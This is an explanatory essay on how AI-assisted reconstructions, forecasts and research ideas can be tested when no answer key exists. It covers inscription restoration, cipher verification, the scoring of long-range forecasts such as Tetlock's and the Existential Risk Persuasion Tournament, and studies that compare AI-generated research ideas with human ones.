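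The scrolls from Herculaneum provide a similar check. Researchers scan a carbonised roll with X-rays, then trace and flatten its layers on a computer. They need software to help find the ink because both the ink and the burnt papyrus contain carbon. They can test this software on loose fragments where photographs show the writing. If it processes only patches smaller than a letter, it can't use patterns in Greek to invent a word. The ink it detects is then largely separate evidence from a language model's suggestion.

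In one damaged passage of the scroll that researchers read in 2026, Apollo first suggested "we are by nature diverse". The adverb was a sensible choice, since related words appear 44 times in the Herculaneum papyri. But the editors had noted that one letter in the previous line could be read differently. When McGovern and colleagues entered that letter instead, Apollo's suggestion became "to do as is in our nature", which also appeared in one of the editors' proposals. The team then checked the images, which strongly supported this version. Apollo's first answer was fluent and suited the author's vocabulary, but it probably rested on a misread letter.

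### Known ancestors and simulated climates

Linguists compare related languages to reconstruct a common ancestor that nobody wrote down. They can test the method on the Romance languages, because their ancestor, Latin, survives in writing. Linguists can use the usual rules of sound change to work back from Italian *capra*, Spanish *cabra* and French *chèvre* to something like *capra*, which is the Latin word for a she-goat.

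The comparison also shows what the method misses. Latin had a one-word passive, such as *amatur*, "is loved", but the Romance languages lost it, so nobody could reconstruct it from them. They also give no good reason to put an *h* at the start of *homo*, "man". Their ordinary words for "horse" lead back to *caballus*, although the standard word in classical prose was *equus*. This isn't exactly an error, because the Romance languages descend from everyday speech, and people did say *caballus*.

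A linguist who knows Latin may steer the reconstruction towards it without meaning to, and an AI model has almost certainly read a great deal of Latin. Knowledge of the answer could not have influenced the method's best-known success. In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure argued from patterns in the vowels that the ancestor of most European languages had sounds that none of its known descendants preserved. At the time, nobody could read Hittite, an ancient language of Anatolia. Scholars later deciphered it, and in 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz showed that it had a consonant in several of the places where Saussure's theory required one.

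Climate scientists estimate past temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. No record of temperatures in the year 1200 survives to check these estimates against, so they test their methods with pseudo-proxy experiments. They simulate a thousand years of climate on a computer, which gives them a known temperature everywhere in the simulation. They then sample the simulated temperatures only at places where real proxies exist, add noise to imitate the imperfections of tree rings or corals, and give the result to the reconstruction method. Finally, they compare the method's output with the full simulation.

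These experiments can expose errors that would be invisible in a reconstruction of the real past. A common method fits a line that predicts temperature from the proxies in recent decades, then applies it to earlier centuries. With noisy proxies, the line is too flat. If the noise in each proxy is independent and has r times the variance of the temperature, then averaging n proxies gives a slope of

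slope = 1 / (1 + r/n)

With r = 4 and a single proxy, the slope is 0.2. In a century that was 1 °C colder than the recent average, the noise largely cancels out over the hundred years. But the method multiplies the cooling by the slope, so it reports only 0.2 °C of cooling. With 20 proxies, the slope is 0.83 and the method reports 0.83 °C. A scientist who saw only the reconstruction might conclude that the past climate had been unusually stable.

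The test is only as realistic as the simulation and the noise. Real tree rings respond to rainfall as well as warmth, and a drought can affect many of them at once. If researchers add independent noise to every proxy, averaging will work better in the experiment than it does on real tree rings. Failing such a test is good evidence against a method, but passing doesn't guarantee that the method will work on real data.

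### Why a cipher can verify its own solution

People using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026, AFP reported that October in *'Mixed feelings'*. One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Nobody had an answer key for these texts either, but a solution can be convincing without one.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys for a 26-letter alphabet, but almost all of them turn a long message into nonsense. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out roughly how long a message must be before only one sensible solution is likely to remain:

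length needed = log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter

Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries perhaps 1.5 because its neighbours make it easier to guess, so the redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter. The number of keys corresponds to 88 bits, and dividing that by 3.2 gives the length needed, about 28 letters. If one fixed key turns several hundred letters into a coherent military report, a coincidence is practically impossible.

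Coherence is much weaker evidence for a restored inscription than for a deciphered message. A cipher solver chooses one key, which determines every letter of the message. A model filling a ten-letter gap chooses all ten letters to suit the context, so they will read well whether or not they are right.

For some ciphers, coherence also doesn't show that a solution is correct. A 15-letter message may have many sensible solutions. If the key is random and as long as the message, every possible text of that length fits some key, so coherence proves nothing. A solver who can choose between several values for each sign, skip inconvenient signs or rearrange the letters is in effect using a very long key too. This is how people have extracted fluent but incompatible messages from the same mysterious manuscript.

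An AI model adds the risk that it will tidy a half-solved text into good prose. To rule this out, someone can write down the key and have a simple program apply it with no corrections. A stricter check is to work out the key from one half of the text and see whether it also decodes the other half. Parts may still be uncertain, because old diplomatic ciphers often used special numbers for people and places, and a number that appears only once could stand for any of several names. A correct solution establishes what the general's correspondent wrote, but not whether it was true.

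### Faces, colours and motives

A skull constrains the shape of a face, and researchers can test a facial reconstruction method on the skulls of people whose photographs survive. But a skull gives little evidence of hairstyle, wrinkles or expression, and an AI image has to depict each of them somehow. Viewers may find the image convincing because it is so detailed, even if there is no evidence for most of the details.

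Scientists can now test some claims about the colours of extinct animals. A few fossil feathers preserve tiny pigment structures, and comparing their shapes with those in living birds can distinguish blacks and greys from reddish browns. Other pigments rarely survive, and most extinct animals have no preserved skin or feathers. When an AI system paints a whole dinosaur in one style, viewers cannot tell which colours are based on fossil evidence and which are invented.

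Claims about motives are even harder to test. An AI system can write a persuasive account of why Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and historians can check its dates, its quotations and whether the supposed motive fits what Caesar did next. But several motives may fit equally well, and Caesar's own explanation was meant to win support. Hiding part of the evidence and asking a model to predict it would test the model's knowledge of events, but historians still couldn't observe Caesar's motive.

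In all these cases, readers need to see which parts rest on evidence. Editors of ancient texts already put square brackets around restored words and dots under doubtful letters. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that a fluent restoration can enter the scholarly record and gain authority without an independent argument to support it. They also acknowledge that their model always produces an answer, with no tested measure of confidence.

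Showing alternatives helps, as Aeneas did when it gave two separate peaks for the date of the *Res Gestae*. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Assael calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". But a list of alternatives can also mislead if it seems to cover every possibility. In Apollo's length-balanced test on inscriptions, the first suggestion was right about 25% of the time and one of the next nineteen about 14% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, all twenty were wrong. An accurate display for the Cyprus stone would therefore list "in year", "from their own means" and "none of these", with an estimated probability for each. A museum could show several versions of a face built on the same skull, with different hair, skin and expressions, and leave blank whatever the bones and DNA don't determine.

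## How can a long-range forecast be judged before its date arrives?

The closest researchers can come to testing a forecast about 2060 is to check forecasts that people made decades ago, whose dates have passed. If those forecasts were good, there would be some reason to trust a forecast that gives a 15% chance of a crewed Mars base in 2060. This test is less direct than hiding part of an inscription and checking whether a model restores it, because no one can check the 2060 forecast itself yet.

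### Why old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, often has to think about events ten or more years away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out for the foundation how accurate forecasts that far ahead tend to be. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts and commissioned another, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

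Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use by 1988 at the latest, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, and the researchers who checked it could find figures only for other years. Some had neither problem, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. (The actual level was about 370.)

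Even a clear hit or miss means little without a probability. Forecasters who are right half of the time have done well if they claimed to be 50% sure but badly if they claimed 90%, and most never gave a number. The difficulty of the questions matters too, since anyone can predict that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Evaluators can account for difficulty by comparing forecasters with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, but the old studies rarely made that possible.

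The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because often nobody had a firm plan to check their forecasts. When one method did better than another, the studies usually couldn't show why. People in the 1960s also used different methods and asked different questions from the foundation's staff, so their record might not apply to today's forecasts.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

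The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by collecting numerical forecasts on precise questions in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of the 25-year dates had passed in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some specialized in the subject of the questions, and the rest were well-educated people from other fields.

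Both groups estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues wanted topics where change is slow but sometimes happens. The name of the American president 25 years ahead would have been too hard to predict, and whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb would have been too easy.

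The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" is a baseline that gives every event a probability of zero.

| Subject | Years ahead | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
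| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists did clearly better than the non-specialists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. When specialists put a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't simply predicting change more often.

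Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders. Both groups beat the baseline, but their errors grew over time about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that borders were harder to forecast because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political science has no equally solid account of why borders change.

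The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. The samples were small, the specialists were largely self-identified, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, and the questions covered a relatively calm period of history.

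The nuclear result also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers asked about the same countries in both years and over three periods, so these three were scored as ten positive outcomes, five of them for Pakistan. The main statistical comparison treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases. A specialist who was right to worry about Pakistan got credit repeatedly, so the specialists' lead is less certain than the comparison suggests.

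Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors and extended them. On border questions, forecasters would reach a Brier score of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, just after 50 years. The nuclear specialists would still score much better than 0.25 after 100 years. But 0.25 is easy to beat when events are uncommon. Answering 0% to every border question would have scored 0.23 over 25 years. A curve based on three time periods is also weak evidence about the next 75 years.

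### How yearly risks add up

Many long-range forecasts are about events that could happen in any year. Suppose the chance is f each year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The event stays away for T years only if it fails to happen every single time, which has probability (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. The risk over 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add the yearly risks would get 100%, and people who average them would get 1%.

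The formula helps show what a 25-year forecast implies for a century if the risk stays constant. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. A century contains four such periods, so the implied chance over 100 years is 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%. Their own forecast for the century was 40%. The other forecasters gave 18% for 25 years, which implies 55% over a century, but they answered 42%.

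That answer could still be reasonable if the forecasters expected the danger to fade as countries disarm. Or they may have started from their first number and raised it too little for the longer period, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest people often do. The figures are group averages, so some individuals may have been closer to the formula than others.

### Why rare events resist scoring

No country used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had begun by 2007. That one event would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a worse Brier score (0.85) than the others (0.73) on the 10-year and 25-year forecasts combined.

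The absence of a war also doesn't show how likely one was. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and the event doesn't happen. The first gave 99% to what happened and the second gave 90%. A standard way to compare them is the likelihood ratio, which divides one probability by the other:

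0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

Since the event did not happen, someone who found the two forecasters equally credible beforehand should now favour the first by about 52 to 48. If it had happened, the odds would have been 10 to 1 in favour of the second. But both forecasters expected it not to happen, so the likely outcome gives almost no evidence about which of them is better. It would take 32 independent questions of this kind, with no event on any of them, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

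Judging forecasts of ordinary events also takes many questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question provides only one outcome, which does little to distinguish a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. If 70% is correct, it takes roughly 140 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

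The choice of scoring rule can help a little. If an event happens, the Brier score is 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.980 for one of 1%, which are nearly the same. The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalties for these two forecasts are 6.9 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then occurs. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.001 and 0.010, so the logarithmic score doesn't separate the two forecasts much better than the Brier score does.

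### Milestones on the way

Evaluators who can't wait can score something that resolves sooner. For example, they might identify who forecasts next year's events well and give more weight to those people's forecasts of later events. Tetlock's nuclear specialists were more accurate than the forecasters they were compared with at both 5 and 25 years. This gives the idea some support, but the earlier and later questions were about the same countries.

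Evaluators can also ask forecasters about earlier milestones. Someone who gives a 15% chance to a Mars base in 2060 could say how likely people are to land there by 2040. If that forecaster says 80% and nobody has landed by then, that is a reason to doubt the 2060 forecast too. A milestone is most useful if people who disagree about the distant event also disagree about the milestone. Such milestones can be hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk, the answer to even one of the best questions would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between forecasters who disagreed.

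Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have the same difficulty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They report that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. They also suggest deciding in advance what would change planners' minds. For example, if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, people who expected AGI to take a long time would need to revise their assumptions.

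Sarma and colleagues also show how unstable the distant forecasts are. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. If full automation ever happens, at least one of the forecasts of 2116 and 2164 will be wrong by 24 years or more, but nobody can yet tell which.

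### Testing AI forecasters on past events

Researchers can run a backtest, which asks a forecaster about past events whose outcomes are already known. People who remember the events can't sincerely forecast them, but a language model can be tested on events that happened after the date its training text ends. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model on questions from news up to April 2025, then tested it on events from May to August of that year.

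Leakage is the main danger. Those researchers' first difficulty was that their starting model had no published training cut-off date. When asked for one, the model usually gave October 2023 or June 2024. They used its release date instead, since it can't have learned from text written after it was released.

Searching for the recent news a forecaster needs can also reveal later information, even when the search engine restricts results by date. Publishers sometimes update old articles, and the order of the results can reflect what turned out to be important. The researchers instead used fixed monthly archives of news and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date.

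The wording of a question can also hint at the answer. One of the paper's sample questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It names no one, but it suggests that Ukraine will have a new prime minister by then. The researchers used a second model to find and rewrite such hints. When they left the hints in, training made the forecasting model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to rely on them.

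Small leaks matter because leading forecasters' scores differ little. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest, where lower scores are better, in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median of a group of very accurate human forecasters scored 0.111. The system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of its search results. A single forecast can draw on many results, so leakage may have affected a larger share of forecasts, and a few leaked answers could account for the 0.003 lead.

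An ordinary backtest also covers only the months or few years after the model's training data ends. To test 25-year forecasts, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1997 and ask it about events up to 2022. Tetlock's forecasters needed about an hour for the nuclear questions alone, but a model could answer thousands of questions.

This idea has several difficulties. Much less digital text survives from before 1997 than today's models learn from, so the old-text model would probably be weaker than current models, and its record might be a poor guide to theirs. Dates are also unreliable, because a book from 1990 may exist online only as a reprint with a later preface. The researchers would know what had happened, and might ask about Pakistan more readily than about a country where nothing changed. They could avoid this by taking questions from lists drawn up at the time.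 But the answers to thousands of questions about the same 25 years would still depend on the same wars, recessions and inventions, so the questions would amount to far fewer independent tests.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, the test introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, collects such questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets and published statistics. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-range forecasting tournaments.

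AI systems have largely caught up with superforecasters on this test. In an earlier comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

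The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compares the latest models with superforecasters indirectly. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the two groups had no questions in common. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

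Critics also dispute what the market questions measure. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of them, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, really test the ability to look up data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, none had clearly beaten that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system could therefore do well by staying close to the price. On another platform, Metaculus, humans still appeared to lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best AI systems would score about 31 there, compared with 36 for the top professionals (higher is better).

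All of these results are for short horizons. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that led another leaderboard for three weeks in a row on questions about the coming week. The paper's own tests used events one day ahead.

Bosse and colleagues tested forecasts over a slightly longer period, using 1,499 questions that resolved within about three months. The best single model they report, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who knew that and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The difference is good evidence of skill over a few months, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting 2060, where neither people nor AI systems have a comparable record.

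### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected long-range forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Most of the experts specialized in risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a forecasting exercise with superforecasters and experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed groups for further debate. Finally, each group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

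The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for 2100, so they also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say and for writing persuasive explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians. The AI figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes The Economist, and the pathogen figures come from Clancy. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

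| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% |

Gaps this large can change decisions. Clancy used the forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger of engineered pandemics, and estimated that the yearly extinction risk implied by the experts' forecasts was 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' figure, speeding up science is not worth the risk if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion.

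The experts' median forecasts for an engineered pathogen were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Under the compounding formula, these imply a yearly risk of about 0.15% until 2030, 0.36% from 2030 to 2050, and only 0.05% afterwards. The experts may have expected defences to improve greatly after 2050. Or they may have raised their answers too little for the extra 50 years, as some of Tetlock's forecasters seem to have done. These medians also don't necessarily describe what any one expert believed.

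The form of the question may also affect the forecast. A reader commented below the announcement that, in the organisers' public survey, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. They argue that this would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing evidence, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do this more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI gave particularly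 extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the announcement, several participants said the discussion took place in slow comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter said 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the lack of movement doesn't show that better discussions would also have failed.

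Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Karger and colleagues found that those most concerned about AI expected others' forecasts to be higher than they were. The organisers are testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range judgment, but a person can know what a group thinks without knowing what will happen. People whose own views are close to the group's may also find its answers easier to guess.

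### Checking the short-range forecasts

Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, a forecast of no change and an extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend baseline.

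Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' medians were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

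The AI results may be only weak evidence for the experts' greater concern. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so the real ratio may be closer to that of a single question. The results also concern the speed of AI progress, and a superforecaster could accept that AI is advancing faster and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

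The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would do little to settle whether the risk by 2100 is high or low.

This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody yet has outcomes for 2100 to compare it with. The check may also have been too crude to find a weak relationship. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If luck greatly affected individual scores, those scores couldn't correlate strongly with anything.

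More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

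## How can speculative science be judged before it is tested?

Many speculative scientific ideas could be tested within months if someone paid for the work, unlike a forecast about 2060, which can't be checked until then. Researchers can therefore collect ratings of untested ideas, have other people do the experiments, and see whether the highly rated ideas turned out better.

### Ratings before and after the work

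In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle text) to propose a new way of prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small check, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones did no better than chance. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

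The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, and the extra detail may have raised their scores.

Reviewers barely agreed about which ideas were good. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same calculation, reviewers of finished papers at an AI conference agreed 71.9% of the time. The best AI judge matched the reviewers of the ideas 53.3% of the time.

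In the follow-up study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 of the ideas to other researchers at random, 19 of them human and 24 from AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers blind:

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
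|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The reversal is less certain because, with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance.

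Luck may also explain part of the fall. The AI ideas in this study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while those in the first study averaged about 5.5. Ideas with unusually high first scores tend to score lower the second time, but that would explain only about half a point of the almost 1.9-point fall.

The first ratings were little help in choosing between individual ideas. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. Reviewers agreed so little with each other that a high correlation was unlikely.

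In the first round, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once they had results, reviewers noticed small gains, missing comparisons and high costs. One AI proposal impressed a reviewer with its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped planned human studies from six AI ideas in this way, though excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

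The second score is still a rating. Reviewers' novelty scores are opinions even when a paper includes experiments, but their effectiveness scores are closer to fact because they could see whether the method had beaten existing ones. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, which may have lowered the AI group's scores.

These results also make it doubtful that AI judges should be graded by how well they match expert opinion. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* compared automated judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, and no AI model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77%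 for another researcher.

*Before the Action* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Experts and an AI judge compared 1,500 pairs of hypotheses, and the two resulting rankings of AI systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But errors on single hypotheses could average out in rankings of whole systems. In biomedicine, tau was only 0.53.

### Predicting the result

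In a stricter test, people and models predict the results of experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions drawn from recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple choice, some required an explanation, and some required a number within an acceptable range. Specialists in the relevant subfields were right about 20% of the time. The 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%.

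The specialists were much better than the models at knowing which predictions to trust. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment, and they were right on about 5% of the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility they reported, but it rose with the specialists' ratings. A laboratory could therefore ask specialists which results are predictable, and rely more on a model's predictions for those. Unfortunately, these are likely to be the least speculative experiments, because their results follow from established principles.

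*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a field where experiments are quick. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, and half of the changes were meant to make the program worse. Five models then predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall.

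Its predictions had an R² of 0.49. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that the predictions are useless for ranking ideas. If the changes follow a bell curve, someone who always picks the idea with the highest prediction can expect

share of the best idea's gain = √R²

where both gains are measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 the share is 0.7, which would save a laboratory many wasted runs. But all five models underestimated large changes, so they would tend to undervalue an exceptional idea. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so a good record on one problem is a poor guide to the next.

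Training a model on past results can help it judge untested ideas. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model learned to pick the better-performing of two research ideas 77.1% of the time. Its accuracy before training was 20.13%, but that is so far below chance that the 50% expected from guessing is a fairer comparison.

Predictions can also test an explanation. If a biologist's account of an enzyme is correct, a person who has read it should usually predict the result of the next experiment better than one who hasn't. *Predictive Credit* (2026) applies this idea to explanations written by AI research agents, scoring each one by how much it improves forecasts of numerical results, so a fluent explanation that doesn't improve them would get no credit.

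### Choosing which experiments to run

Scientists also need to decide which experiments are worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill by the results of the experiments an AI model chose. The model designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a second AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so the model's own coding ability did not affect the comparison. The model could use one processor for 40 hours, and its final score came from data it had never seen. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

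The main measure compares how much processor time each needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's time / model's time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because the results varied greatly between problems. Nobody had to judge whether an experiment looked promising, so a persuasive proposal did not raise the multiplier unless it worked.

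Quick feedback seems to have helped the model, which saw a score after each submission in the main test. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores on four of the problems and did not tell the model how they would grade it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on those problems fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be due to chance, and the human experts had not faced this harder version. Still, the harder version is relevant because scientists often have to work without a clear score.

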